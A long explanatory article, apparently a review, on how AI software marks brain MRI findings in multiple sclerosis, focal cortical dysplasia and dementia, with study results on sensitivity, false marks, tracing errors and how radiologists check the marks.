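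A program that segments the two scans separately must then match their lesions. The tool that Sieber, Rusche and colleagues (2024) tested in *Automated assessment of brain MRIs in multiple sclerosis patients* subtracts the old mask from the new one. It counts each remaining region as growth if it touches an old lesion and as a new lesion otherwise. iQ-MS has a similar rule and treats contact at a corner as touching. Both rules misclassify a new lesion as growth if it forms right beside an old one.

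Current guidelines also don't define an enlarging lesion precisely, as *Limited added value of systematic spinal cord MRI vs brain MRI alone* points out, and readers often disagree. Federau, Hainc and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the quality and the productivity of neuroradiological reading*, measured agreement between pairs of readers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.5 for new lesions and only 0.08 for slowly expanding ones. A clinician who doubts an "enlarging" mark therefore has no firm standard to check it against.

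Finally, the program colours the lesions. Pixyl.Neuro.MS uses red for new lesions, yellow for enlarging ones and blue for stable ones. iQ-MS uses blue for new lesions and green for enlarging ones. A radiologist who moves between hospitals could therefore mistake a new lesion for a stable one, even when both programs are correct. The viewer that Combès and colleagues built uses red for both new and growing lesions, so the person reading the scan has to tell them apart.

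### A coloured mask compared with aligned images

Some software aligns the old and new scans but draws no lesion mask. One example is Jazz, made by the Swiss company AI Medical, which lets the radiologist switch between the aligned scans with one click. The idea is that the eye is very good at noticing sudden changes, so a new lesion seems to appear suddenly when the image switches.

Mastilović and colleagues compared Jazz with Pixyl.Neuro.MS on the same 35 patients. The same two readers, a neuroradiologist with 15 years of experience and a trainee with four, used Jazz first and Pixyl six months later, with the cases in a different order. Patient-level sensitivity was 22.2% for the original routine reports, 77.8% to 88.9% with Jazz and 100% with Pixyl. Specificity was 26.9% for Pixyl alone and 96.2% to 100% when the readers used it.

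Nine patients had new lesions and 26 didn't, so the percentages translate into these counts:

| Reading | Patients with new lesions identified (of 9) | Patients wrongly flagged (of 26) | New lesions found (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Reader 1 with Jazz | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Reader 2 with Jazz | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Pixyl alone | 9 | 19 | not given |
| Reader 1 with Pixyl | 9 | 0 | 19 |
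| Reader 2 with Pixyl | 9 | 1 | 20 |

If the readers had accepted every red patch, they would have reported active disease in 19 patients who had no new lesions. Reader 1 rejected the marks in all 19, and reader 2 in at least 18. This is direct evidence that clinicians can catch false marks when they can compare the marked tissue on both scans.

This result is weaker because the same two readers set the reference standard. The paper also appears to contradict itself. The text says that the radiologists kept none of Pixyl's 61 false marks, but the accuracy table implies that reader 2 wrongly flagged one patient. Both can be true only if reader 2 added a false lesion that the software hadn't marked.

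The comparison with routine reports is weaker. Other radiologists wrote those reports during normal work, often under time pressure, whereas the study's readers worked in a prepared setting and looked only for new lesions. Neither reader read the scans without software. Some of the rise from two patients to seven or more must be due to the software, but the study can't show how much.

The study also does not show that a mask is better than aligned images alone. Pixyl's advantage over Jazz was one patient for reader 1 and two for reader 2, and reader 1 found 19 lesions with each program. The readers also used Pixyl second, so any benefit from practice would have favoured Pixyl.

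With numbers this small, errors in the paper matter. The abstract gives 19 patients with new lesions, but the results section gives nine, and only nine fits the published percentages. According to the results section, reader 2 found lesions in eight patients when using Pixyl, but the reported sensitivity of 100% requires nine. If eight is correct, reader 2's sensitivity with Pixyl was 88.9%, the same as reader 1's with Jazz.

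Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the companies that make the programs. According to the paper, authors without such ties did the analysis, and neither company had used these scans to develop its software. The researchers tested version 1.8.7 of Pixyl.Neuro.MS, and later releases are meant to reduce false marks.

Federau and colleagues had earlier tested Jazz on 117 pairs of scans from three centres, with two readers at each. The reference standard contained 96 new lesions. On average, the readers found 63 of them with Jazz, while the routine reports had described 24. So even without AI marks, readers can find many more lesions than routine reports describe, although they still missed about a third.

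They also reported more false lesions, an average of 18 compared with five in the routine reports. Jazz had made no marks that could have caused these errors. Readers who look harder for new lesions probably make more false calls whether or not the software draws a mask.

This study's comparison with routine reports has the same weakness, and the study isn't fully independent of the later one. Mastilović and a senior co-author of the 2025 paper were the readers at one centre. Federau, who is affiliated with AI Medical, was a reader at another.

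### The same readers with and without a mask

Combès and colleagues tested the effect of a mask more directly. A senior neuroradiologist, a senior neurologist and a junior radiologist marked new lesions in scans from 48 patients, first without the AI's mask and then, two weeks later, with it. They had aligned images both times, so the mask was the main difference between the two readings.

| | Neuroradiologist | Neurologist | Junior radiologist |
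|---|---|---|---|
| New lesions found without the mask | 66% | 60% | 61% |
| New lesions found with the mask | 84% | 82% | 75% |
| Software marks rejected (of 121) | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Lesions added that the mask lacked | 9 | 4 | 1 |

At the patient level, average sensitivity rose from 74% to 90%. No reader reported new lesions in a patient who had none, with or without the mask.

A later consensus judged 12 of the software's 121 marks to be false, and all three readers had rejected 11 of those 12. This supports the Pixyl study's finding that readers catch most false marks. The readers also rejected some correct marks. The junior radiologist rejected 18, and since only 12 marks were false, at least six of the 18 were real lesions.

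The readers did much worse with lesions the software had missed. The published counts imply that the mask left out 27 of the 136 real lesions. With the mask on screen, the neuroradiologist added nine of these, the neurologist four and the junior radiologist one. The junior radiologist also saved the most time. Combès and colleagues saw this as a sign that readers might trust the software too much.

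Comparing each reader's two sessions raises a similar concern. In 103 instances, a reader found a lesion with the mask after missing it without the mask. In another 30, a reader found a lesion without the mask but then failed to report it with the mask. Some of those 30 are surely normal inconsistency, since nobody reads a scan the same way twice. The study didn't include a second session without the mask, which would have shown how many to expect.

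Every reader used the mask in the second session, two weeks after the first instead of the four the FDA recommends, so practice or memory may have increased the measured benefit. The two senior readers also decided which lesions were real. The study is still better evidence for the mask than a comparison with routine reports, because the same people read the same aligned images both times.

### Lesions that take up contrast agent

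Radiologists can also look for recent inflammation on a single scan. They inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium, which leaks into actively inflamed lesions and makes them bright on T1-weighted images. A lesion that brightens this way is usually no more than eight weeks old.

Schlaeger, Shit and colleagues (2023), in *AI-based detection of contrast-enhancing MRI lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, tested a program for finding such lesions on 504 examinations from a hospital not involved in its development. Two neuroradiologists identified 164 lesions. The program found 73 of them, missed 91 and made 22 false marks. Its threshold of 0.98 resulted in few false marks but many missed lesions. The program by Combès and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01, though scores from different networks aren't directly comparable.

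The lesions the program missed tended to be small and faint. In a sample that one neuroradiologist examined, they averaged 3.5 mm across, compared with 5.7 mm for those it found. The program also missed 11 of the 12 sampled lesions in the lower part of the brain, which includes the brainstem and cerebellum. It missed the lesion in 24 of the 46 patients who had a single lesion of this kind.

Despite this weakness, overall accuracy in the study was 94% to 96% per examination because most examinations had no such lesions. No radiologist used the program to read scans, so we don't know how many of the 91 missed lesions a reader would have found. Schlaeger and colleagues suggest using it as a second reader. That would be safest if the radiologist finished searching before seeing the marks.

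### Does the software save time?

Combès and colleagues found that the mask cut average reading time by 78 to 112 seconds per patient, from roughly five minutes. Sieber and colleagues reported larger savings when a radiology resident assessed a first scan and three follow-up scans for each of 35 patients, with and without AI. The AI saved 3.3 to 3.9 minutes per follow-up scan but almost no time on the first scan. Without AI the resident needed about nine minutes per scan, partly because the task included counting lesions by location.

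Correcting the software took up some of that time. Each false mark or missed lesion added about 14 seconds. If each of Pixyl's 61 false marks in 35 patients took that long to reject, the work would add about 25 seconds per patient. The study by Sieber and colleagues didn't report whether the resident's findings became more accurate with AI, so it can't show whether faster reading also meant less checking.

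Time savings may be smaller in routine work. In one experiment, four radiologists counted the lesions of 50 patients, first without a program called mdbrain and then with it six weeks later. The average time fell from 287 to 196 seconds, according to Health Imaging's *AI assistance helps rads shave 1/3 of their reporting times*.

*Prospective clinical evaluation of automatic lesion assessment in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2025) later tested mdbrain on 112 patients having routine follow-up scans on eight scanner models. Four neuroradiologists assessed the scans with and without the program. Using it saved them an average of 27 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance, but they found it helpful in 87% of cases.

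The same study found a positive predictive value of between 0.35 and 0.65, so many of the program's positive results were false. Its negative predictive value for new lesions was 0.89, which the researchers see as support for using the program to sort cases by priority. But radiologists working without AI had reported a new lesion in about 11 of every 100 cases the program left unmarked, which is too many for a radiologist to skip or skim the unmarked scans.

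The Pixyl and Jazz study doesn't show whether the software saves time, because the researchers didn't time the two readers without software. Readings averaged 2 minutes 46 seconds with Pixyl and 3 minutes 33 seconds with Jazz.

### When new lesions are rare

More than half of the 48 patients in the reader study by Combès and colleagues had new lesions, partly because the researchers had chosen people likely to have active disease. New activity is much rarer in patients on strong drugs. *Value of Annual MRI Monitoring in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis*, a study of people taking one such drug, ocrelizumab, found it on 29 of 1,639 scans, or 1.8%.

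At that rate, 1,000 scans would include 18 with new activity. Combès and colleagues measured a patient-level sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 84%. Software with those rates would flag about 16 of the 18, along with about 157 scans with no new activity, so the radiologist would see about ten false alarms for every correct flag. Readers might get used to rejecting marks and dismiss real lesions too. A study in which many patients have new activity can't measure that risk.

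Newer results still lack a suitable comparison group. CEA's *Multiple Sclerosis* (2026), a news item from the French public research organisation, describes a study of Pixyl.Neuro.MS in 83 patients with suspected disease progression. AI-assisted reading found significantly more new lesions than the routine reports had, and combining its findings with clinical information changed the treatment strategy for 10% of patients. This study also compared a dedicated AI-assisted reading with reports from normal clinical work, so it can't show how many of those changes a careful reading without AI would have prompted.

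A British randomised trial could provide a better comparison. The ISRCTN trial registry describes a three-site study in which neuroradiologists assess scans with or without a program called icobrain ms. According to the UK's Health Research Authority, the program supplies a written report and images that highlight areas of change.

The program's maker, icometrix, has also registered *Clinical Impact Through AI-assisted MS Care*, a trial with a standard-care group. The trial plans to measure clinical decisions and patient outcomes, among other things, but is listed as not yet enrolling.

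## Epilepsy: marking suspected cortical malformations

Focal cortical dysplasia (FCD) is a small malformation of the cortex that can cause epilepsy. It forms while the brain is developing, so it is probably present on every scan the patient has had, including those that radiologists reported as normal. Earlier scans are therefore little help in checking a region the AI has highlighted, although radiologists can use them this way in multiple sclerosis.

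About 30% of people with epilepsy continue to have seizures after trying at least two suitable drugs, according to *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If the cause is a focal cortical dysplasia (FCD), surgeons can often remove it. Around 65% of patients then become seizure-free, according to *Detection of epileptogenic focal cortical dysplasia using graph neural networks* (Ripart, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the software that most of this section covers.

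When nobody can see a lesion on the MRI, the patient may need electrodes implanted in the brain to locate the source of the seizures, or may never be offered surgery. Marking an overlooked focal cortical dysplasia (FCD) can therefore make surgery possible, but a false mark can lead to needless tests or draw attention to healthy tissue.

### How often experts find an FCD

The signs of an FCD include thickened cortex, a blurred boundary between the cortex and the white matter, and an unusual fold. Some FCDs also show the transmantle sign, a bright band on FLAIR that runs from the cortex towards a ventricle. All of these signs can be faint.

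In *A public benchmark for human performance*, Walger, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) measured how well people find focal cortical dysplasias (FCDs). Twenty-eight readers looked at T1 and FLAIR scans from 85 patients of the University Hospital Bonn. Five readers were physicians who rated themselves as FCD experts, 20 were other physicians, and three had no medical training. They first judged whether each scan was healthy, then marked any suspected lesion with a point and a box. Later, they went back to any FCD scans they had called healthy and tried to locate the lesion.

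The researchers counted a lesion as found if the reader's box overlapped a box around the reference outline by more than 0.22, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also selected 28 of the patients as a test set for future software.

| Readers | Lesions found, all 85 patients | Lesions found, 28-patient test set |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 68% | 49% |
| Other physicians | 45% | 26% |
| No medical training | 27% | 5% |

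The 49% partly reflects how the 28 test patients were chosen. Thirteen were included because at most three readers had found their lesions, which nearly guarantees a low score. The other 15 were those whose results best predicted a reader's overall performance. The experts' rate for the whole group was 68%, so they missed about one lesion in three.

Even that may be a little harsh on the readers, because their scores on these 85 patients came from images alone. In a larger group that included these patients, the physicians did better after seeing clinical notes. All 85 had type II FCD, though, so the benchmark doesn't cover type I, which is often harder to see.

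### From traced surfaces to a report

The Multi-centre Epilepsy Lesion Detection (MELD) project makes free software that looks for FCDs. The software treats the cortex as a folded sheet and measures it at many points, instead of classifying voxels as the multiple sclerosis programs do.

A separate program, FreeSurfer, prepares the sheet. It uses the T1-weighted scan to trace the boundary between white matter and cortex, and then the outer surface of the cortex. The strip between the two lines is the cortical ribbon. FreeSurfer covers each surface with a mesh, and MELD converts this to a standard mesh with 163,842 points on each side of the brain.

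The software records 11 measurements at each point. One is thickness, the distance between the two surfaces. Another is grey–white contrast, which compares the brightness of the cortex with that of the white matter 1 mm below the boundary, so a blurred boundary gives low contrast. Three describe the folding, and the other six, for patients who have a FLAIR scan, are FLAIR brightness at different depths.

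Cortex is naturally thicker in some places than in others, so the software compares each value with those of healthy people at the same point. If healthy cortex at one point averages 2.5 mm thick, with a standard deviation of 0.25 mm, a patient's measurement of 3.25 mm there is three standard deviations above average, which is suspicious. The software also compares each point with its counterpart on the other side of the brain. These comparisons and one corrected version of thickness bring the total to 34 values per point.

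A neural network uses the values to score each point. A threshold then removes low-scoring points, and a size filter deletes any cluster of fewer than 100 neighbouring points (roughly half a square centimetre). The remaining clusters are marked on the patient's T1 scan and on a model of the brain's surface.

The software then writes a report that lists each mark's location, size and confidence score, and the measurements inside it. The report also shows how much each measurement contributed to the result, calculated with integrated gradients. In one example from Ripart and colleagues, the measurements behind a mark with 93% confidence were a blurred boundary, thick cortex and abnormal FLAIR brightness. A radiologist can look for all three on the scan, so the report is more useful than a coloured patch alone.

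### Judging single points or using context

The project's 2022 version, MELD FCD, classified every point separately. In *Interpretable surface-based detection of focal cortical dysplasias*, Spitzer, Ripart and colleagues (2022) used a simple network to predict whether a point belonged to a lesion from the 33 values then in use for that point. The program joined the positive points into clusters afterwards. It found 67% of lesions, counting marks just outside the experts' outline, but made up to 12 false marks in a single patient.

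Judging each point separately can lead to false marks because healthy brains also have irregularities. A point with slightly thick cortex might belong to an FCD or a harmless fold, and measurements at that point alone may not distinguish the two. *Robust and Generalisable Segmentation of Subtle Epilepsy-causing Lesions* (Spitzer, Ripart and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a network that also uses the surrounding area. It scored 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the earlier design, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

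MELD Graph, the 2025 version, develops this idea with a U-Net adapted to a mesh, which is a kind of graph. Each calculation combines a point with its six neighbours. The network repeats this on progressively coarser meshes, down to one with only 42 points, so its final score for one point can depend on the whole hemisphere. It was also trained to estimate how far each point was from the lesion, which helped it learn which areas were outside the lesion.

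Ripart and colleagues compared the two versions on 116 patients and 101 controls from three hospitals that had supplied no training data:

| | 2022 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 46% | 76% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 72% |
| Specificity | 47% | 56% |

The new version made fewer false marks, so a much larger share of its marks were correct. It didn't find more lesions in this test, and may have found slightly fewer. In the main test set of 260 patients, no patient had more than three false marks.

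The researchers calculated the 76% only from marks in patients who had an FCD. They left out marks in controls, although 44% of the controls had at least one. They also counted a lesion as found if a mark came within 20 mm of the experts' outline. This margin allows for disagreement among experts, whose outlines of the same FCD overlap by only 42% on average, but it also means that a mark beside the lesion can count as correct.

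These results also relied on a correction for differences between scanners, which requires at least 20 scans from the hospital's own machine. Without the correction, specificity fell from 56% to 39%, while sensitivity barely changed.

The most encouraging result is that MELD Graph found lesions that radiologists had missed. Of the 80 patients in the main test set whose MRI had at some point been reported as normal, it found the FCD in 51 (64%). But someone must eventually have located each of these lesions, because scoring required an outline. The data therefore exclude patients whose FCD nobody has found, and the software may do worse on them.

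MELD Graph gave some of these finds low confidence scores. In one patient, it gave a score of 7% to an FCD that five experts had missed. A radiologist who ignored every mark below 50% would have missed it too. The scores matched the share of correct marks fairly well, but the researchers checked this only in patients who had an FCD. In a clinic where most patients have none, a mark with 50% confidence will be right less than half the time.

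### When FreeSurfer traces the wrong line

All of MELD's measurements depend on the traced surfaces. If the cortex at a lesion is 4 mm thick and FreeSurfer draws the inner boundary 3 mm too far out, the software measures a thickness of 1 mm. It also measures the brightness of some cortex as if it were white matter.

In *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm* (April 2026), Esmeraldo, Chambers and colleagues studied how often this happens. They ran MELD Graph on 120 patients with FCD and 121 controls from two public collections. One of these, the Bonn set from the human benchmark, supplied 84 of the patients. They didn't correct for scanner differences, because a hospital trying the software on its first few patients couldn't either.

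The software marked the lesion in 82 of the 120 patients, a sensitivity of 68%, or 69% after automated quality control excluded one patient. It made at least one mark in 69 of the 121 controls (57%). One of those marks was on a real lesion left by a stroke, and the researchers didn't count it as an error.

Two radiologists then laid the traced surfaces over the scans. They recorded a fault if the tracing left out more than 5 mm of brain tissue or at least half of the lesion. Their separate judgements agreed for 236 of the 241 people.

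| Type of error | Total | Linked to faulty tracing | Linked errors left after automated quality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an FCD but no mark | 19 | 4 (21%) | 4 |
| False marks in patients | 28 | 7 (25%) | 6 |
| False marks in controls | 88 | 14 (16%) | 10 |

MELD's automated quality control looks for extreme values across the brain, so it catches scans on which the tracing failed almost everywhere. It excluded only three people, one patient and two controls. It caught none of the faults behind the missed lesions because each affected one small area, so a scan can pass this check and still have a tracing error at a lesion.

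The researchers then corrected the tracing by hand and reran MELD Graph for six patients whose lesions lay in badly traced cortex. Before correction, four of these patients had no marks and two had only wrong ones. After correction, the software marked the lesion in four of the six, but in one of the other two a false mark appeared where there had been none. In six of eight controls, correction removed the false mark linked to the tracing fault. However, some of the controls had other marks, and the results for individual cases list only two of the eight as completely unmarked afterwards.

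Correcting the tracing changed the result, which is good evidence that faulty tracing causes some of the errors, though it accounts for only a minority of them. Adding the four recovered lesions to the original 82 would raise sensitivity from 68% to 72%, and two more unmarked controls would raise specificity from 43% to 45%. These gains may be overestimates, because the radiologists knew where the lesions were when they made the corrections.

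The kind of lesion affected is more worrying than the number, because lesions that were easy for people to see were more likely to have faulty tracing. This is probably because the distortion that makes a lesion noticeable to radiologists also causes errors in FreeSurfer. In one patient, radiologists gave the lesion the highest visibility rating on FLAIR, but FreeSurfer had labelled most of it as white matter, and MELD Graph made no mark. MELD Graph also tended to miss lesions that were clearer on FLAIR than on T1, even though people find FCDs most easily on FLAIR. An unmarked scan is therefore no reason to skip the ordinary search, even for an obvious lesion.

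A radiologist can't detect a tracing error from the coloured patch. The patch shows where the measurements were unusual, and it looks the same whether the cortex is abnormal or the traced line is in the wrong place. The report doesn't help either, because its figures for thickness, contrast and confidence all come from the same tracing.

The traced surfaces do reveal the fault when drawn over the T1 scan. The inner line should follow the edge of the white matter, and the outer line should follow the edge of the brain. In one control, the outer line ran almost 9 mm inside the true edge, beside a false mark. Anyone who knows the anatomy could see that the measurements there were worthless. But the check requires time and special viewing software, and Esmeraldo and colleagues point out that most clinicians don't know how to do it.

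### What a mark means in a mixed clinic

The same study allows a more realistic estimate of how far to trust a mark. Its 120 patients with FCD fall into three groups:

- 82 had a mark on the lesion, sometimes with a false mark elsewhere
- 19 had no mark
- 19 had only marks in the wrong place

Of the 101 patients with a mark, 82 (81%) had at least one that was right. But everyone in this group had an FCD, and most people scanned for epilepsy in a clinic may not have one.

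If 200 of 1,000 scans (20%) contained an FCD, then at the study's rates the software would mark the lesion in about 137 of them (200 × 82/120). Another 32 or so (200 × 19/120) would have only wrong marks, and about 32 would have none. The software would also mark about 456 of the 800 scans without an FCD (800 × 69/121). Of the roughly 625 marked scans, 137 (22%) would be marked in the right place.

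The result depends heavily on the mix of patients:

| Scans that contain an FCD | Marked scans, per 1,000 | Marked in the right place | Share of marked scans | Unmarked scans that contain an FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 584 | 34 | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | 625 | 137 | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 706 | 342 | 48% | 27% |

A surgical centre whose patients have already had EEG and other tests might fall near the bottom row. A general hospital that ran the software on everyone with a first seizure would probably fall near the top row or above it, where about 16 of every 17 marked scans would be false alarms. The last column shows the opposite trend, with an unmarked scan being fairly reassuring in the general hospital, mainly because FCD is rare there, but not in the surgical centre.

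The estimate assumes that people without an FCD resemble the study's controls. Real patients have other abnormalities, such as tumours and scars, and MELD may mark some of those. These marks would be wrong as diagnoses of FCD but could still be useful.

### A test in children

Most patients in earlier tests of these tools were adults, although doctors would like to find FCDs in childhood, before years of seizures affect development. *Deep learning-based detection of focal cortical dysplasia in children* (Dell'Orco, De Vita and colleagues, September 2026) tested MELD Graph on 70 children scanned at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Radiologists had reported a suspected FCD in 34 and no lesion in the other 36, who had been scanned because of seizures, abnormal EEGs or suspected malformations. The study also tested 3D-nnUNet, a program that works on voxels and doesn't need FreeSurfer.

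| | MELD Graph | 3D-nnUNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions found (of 38) | 24 | 18 |
| Sensitivity per child | 71% | 53% |
| Specificity per child | 47% | 86% |
| False marks, all 70 children | 25 | 7 |

The paper gives MELD Graph a positive predictive value of 86%, counting only the children with a reported lesion. The percentages imply that 21 of its 25 false marks were in the other 36 children. Across all 70 children, 24 of its 49 marks (49%) were on lesions. Dell'Orco and colleagues consider it misleading to include children without lesions, since they can add false marks but never correct ones. Excluding them makes sense when comparing how well programs locate lesions, but a radiologist who doesn't yet know which children have a lesion needs the 49% figure.

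Based on these results, in a clinic where 20% of children had an FCD, about one in four scans marked by MELD Graph would be marked correctly, compared with one in two for 3D-nnUNet (leaving out scans with an FCD that have only wrong marks). But 3D-nnUNet would miss about 35 more of every 200 children with an FCD than MELD Graph would. MELD Graph's extra false alarms may well be acceptable for a child already being considered for surgery, but probably not for routine use on every scan.

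The reference standard was mostly the radiologists' reports. Tissue examined after surgery confirmed an FCD in only eight children, and three of the reported lesions turned out to be something else. If the software marked a lesion that the radiologists had missed, that couldn't count as a success, so the study can't show how many overlooked FCDs the software would find.

FreeSurfer again affected the results. With MELD Graph 2.2.2, the version Esmeraldo and colleagues used, an improved FLAIR scan seemed to reduce false marks sharply. That difference disappeared with version 2.2.5, which includes small fixes to the tracing. Newer versions may therefore have fewer of the faults found in April, but nobody has repeated that analysis.

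Detection rates can be much higher in selected patients. In *Comparison of volume‐ and surface‐based magnetic resonance imaging morphometry algorithms*, Bücheler, Reisert and colleagues (2026) report that MELD Graph found 32 of 34 lesions (94%) in 32 people who had had surgery for FCD. All had high-quality scans from one model of scanner. The researchers had excluded 67 other patients because the lesion involved the tip of the temporal lobe, where a blurred boundary is hard to interpret. They could also outline every included lesion on the MRI, so a hospital shouldn't expect 94% for patients whose scans look normal.

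### Do clinicians reject the false marks?

Nobody seems to have published a study in which clinicians look for FCDs on the same scans with and without the software's marks, so we don't know how often they would reject a false mark or be persuaded by it. Walger and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how physicians work with these programs. Esmeraldo and colleagues accept the many false marks provided that experienced neuroradiologists can review them efficiently, which remains unmeasured.

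The nearest evidence comes from the Berlin study, in which an experienced neuroradiologist reviewed every mark and rejected 25 as false. For two other marks, she changed her mind and decided there was a plausible lesion that the original report had missed. Neither lesion fitted the child's EEG or seizures. Dell'Orco and colleagues suggest that the software may have influenced her, which would be automation bias. The lesions could also be real but harmless, and two cases are too few to tell.

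The good results from multiple sclerosis may not carry over. Readers there rejected nearly all the false marks, but they could compare the marked spot on two scans taken at different times. With an FCD, the reader has to decide whether a slightly thick or blurred patch of cortex is abnormal, on a scan where experts often disagree. The software is also meant to find lesions that people can't easily see, so not seeing one is a weak reason to reject a mark.

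### Checking a mark against EEG, PET and the seizures

Epilepsy teams have other evidence that doesn't depend on the MRI. A genuine FCD isn't necessarily the source of a patient's seizures, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues state that imaging alone can never establish that it is. Doctors look for agreement between several tests, each giving an indirect clue.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. If it captures a seizure, it can show roughly where the seizure starts. The seizure's symptoms can also help locate the source. Twitching that begins in the left hand, for example, suggests a source near the part of the right hemisphere that controls that hand. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive form of sugar to show where the brain uses less energy than normal between seizures, as it often does around the source.

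A FreeSurfer error can't affect any of these tests, so their agreement with a mark is extra evidence in a way that MELD's own confidence score is not. In the Berlin study, a child neurologist compared the false marks with the children's EEGs and seizures and found only one mark potentially consistent with them, so these checks would have cast doubt on nearly all the false marks. The neurologist didn't make the same comparison for the correct marks, so we don't know how many real lesions the checks would also have cast doubt on.

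In the patients studied by Bücheler and colleagues, the FCD was in the same lobe as the seizure onset on scalp EEG in 90.6% of cases. But surgeons rarely operate when the tests disagree, so a group of operated patients will show good agreement. A lobe is also large, so a false mark elsewhere in the correct lobe would still match the EEG.

PET is better at supporting a mark than at ruling one out. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues, it detects 60% to 90% of seizure sources in the temporal lobe but only 30% to 67% elsewhere. In the Bonn benchmark, 61% of the FCDs were in the frontal lobe and 6% in the temporal lobe. A normal PET scan is therefore weak evidence against a frontal mark. The area of low energy use also tends to be larger than the seizure source, so it can't show exactly where to cut.

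Electrodes placed inside the brain provide more direct evidence, but placing them requires an operation. *Lesion detection in epilepsy surgery* (2024) describes a prospective study of children who were about to have electrodes implanted. The doctors planned the placement in the usual way before running an FCD algorithm, so the software could not influence the original plan. They then checked whether that plan already covered the algorithm's top three marks.

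MELD Graph isn't a regulated medical device, but the MELD Project's *Graph based FCD lesion segmentation* page reports that more than 100 hospitals were using it for research by December 2025. Ripart's March 2026 talk, *Neural Networks for Detection of Subtle Epilepsy Lesions in MRI*, described some of these hospitals' patients. One was a 14-year-old girl in Melbourne with three normal MRI reports. MELD and PET both pointed to the right frontal lobe, surgeons removed an FCD there, and six months later she had no seizures and was off medication. Cases like hers show how a correct mark can help when another test supports it. But they are selected successes, and no one has reported how many marks at those hospitals led to further tests that found nothing.

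## Dementia: measuring shrunken regions and marking treatment side effects

In dementia, the coloured region on a scan often covers normal anatomy rather than a lesion. Software may outline the hippocampus, which is important for memory and usually shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, and compare its size with that of healthy people. Radiologists call this volumetry. Other programs classify the whole scan as Alzheimer's disease or not and add a heatmap. Newer programs mark the swelling and bleeding that some Alzheimer's drugs cause, and those marks can affect whether a patient gets the next dose.

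### From one hippocampus to a percentile

Volumetry software segments a T1-weighted scan into labelled structures and counts the voxels in each. If it assigns 3,200 voxels of 1 mm³ to a patient's left hippocampus, the measured volume is 3.2 ml.

People with larger heads tend to have larger hippocampi, so the software also measures the space inside the skull. Because this space stays the same when the brain shrinks, it shows roughly how large the brain used to be. If the patient's skull holds 1,600 ml and the healthy average is 1,500 ml, a simple correction changes the hippocampal volume from 3.2 ml to 3.2 × 1,500/1,600 = 3.0 ml.

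The software then compares the corrected volume with those of healthy people of the same age, and usually the same sex. If their average is 3.5 ml with a standard deviation of 0.4 ml, the patient's z-score is (3.0 − 3.5)/0.4 = −1.25. On a normal bell curve, about 11% of healthy people have a lower score, so the report puts this hippocampus at the 11th percentile.

A small error in the outline changes that result a lot:

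| | Measured volume | Corrected volume | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outline | 3.2 ml | 3.00 ml | −1.25 | 11th |
| Outline leaves out 0.2 ml | 3.0 ml | 2.81 ml | −1.72 | 4th |
| Outline includes 0.2 ml too much | 3.4 ml | 3.19 ml | −0.78 | 22nd |
| Correct outline, no head-size correction | 3.2 ml | 3.20 ml | −0.75 | 23rd |

If the report flags everything below the 5th percentile, only the second patient gets a warning, although all four rows describe the same brain.

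A radiologist could not see a 0.2 ml error on the overlay if it were spread evenly over the surface of the hippocampus. A hippocampus of this size is roughly a cylinder 40 mm long and 10 mm across, with a surface of about 1,400 mm², so the error would form a layer 0.14 mm thick, or about a seventh of a voxel. A radiologist can catch a gross failure, such as a label that covers a cyst or stops halfway along the hippocampus, but an outline can look correct and still be wrong enough to change the percentile.

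The reference group matters just as much, but the overlay doesn't show it. If another company's healthy volunteers averaged 3.3 ml instead of 3.5 ml, the volume measured from the same correct outline would be at the 23rd percentile.

### What a low percentile leaves open

By definition, 5% of healthy people are below the 5th percentile for any one structure. A report that lists 20 structures will therefore flag an average of one per healthy person. If the volumes were independent, 64% of healthy people would have at least one flag. They aren't, so the true share is lower, but a single flag is still common in healthy people.

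Alzheimer's disease can shrink the hippocampus, but so can frontotemporal dementia and long-standing epilepsy, and some people have always had a small one. Conversely, someone whose hippocampal volume started at the 90th percentile can lose a good deal of tissue and still look average, and only an earlier scan would reveal the loss.

The pattern of shrinkage across the brain helps distinguish types of dementia. Frontotemporal dementia tends to shrink the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, while Alzheimer's disease more often affects the hippocampus and the parietal lobes. But these patterns overlap, and MRI doesn't show amyloid and tau, the proteins that define Alzheimer's disease. Christodoulou, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2025) note in *From Lesion to Decision* that PET scans can show both proteins in living patients, and that misdiagnosis remains common in ordinary practice.

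### Do volumetry reports help readers?

*Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test. Nine people read scans from 16 patients with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with frontotemporal dementia and 15 healthy controls, both with and without a report that plotted regional brain volumes against those of 461 healthy people. The readers were three consultants, three radiologists in training and three image analysts with no clinical role.

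With the report, the group as a whole detected more volume loss and more Alzheimer's disease. Only the consultants became significantly more accurate overall, and their agreement with the true diagnosis rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.55. The most experienced readers gained the most, which is a little surprising. Perhaps they were better at judging when a number fitted the scan and when to ignore it, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

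In *Artificial intelligence-based rapid brain volumetry substantially improves differential diagnosis in dementia*, Rudolph, Rueckel and colleagues (2024) found a larger and wider benefit. Seven radiologists, from residents to neuroradiologists, read 55 scans from a similar mix of people. For Alzheimer's disease, accuracy rose from 0.800 without the software to 0.926 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists always read the scans without the software first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

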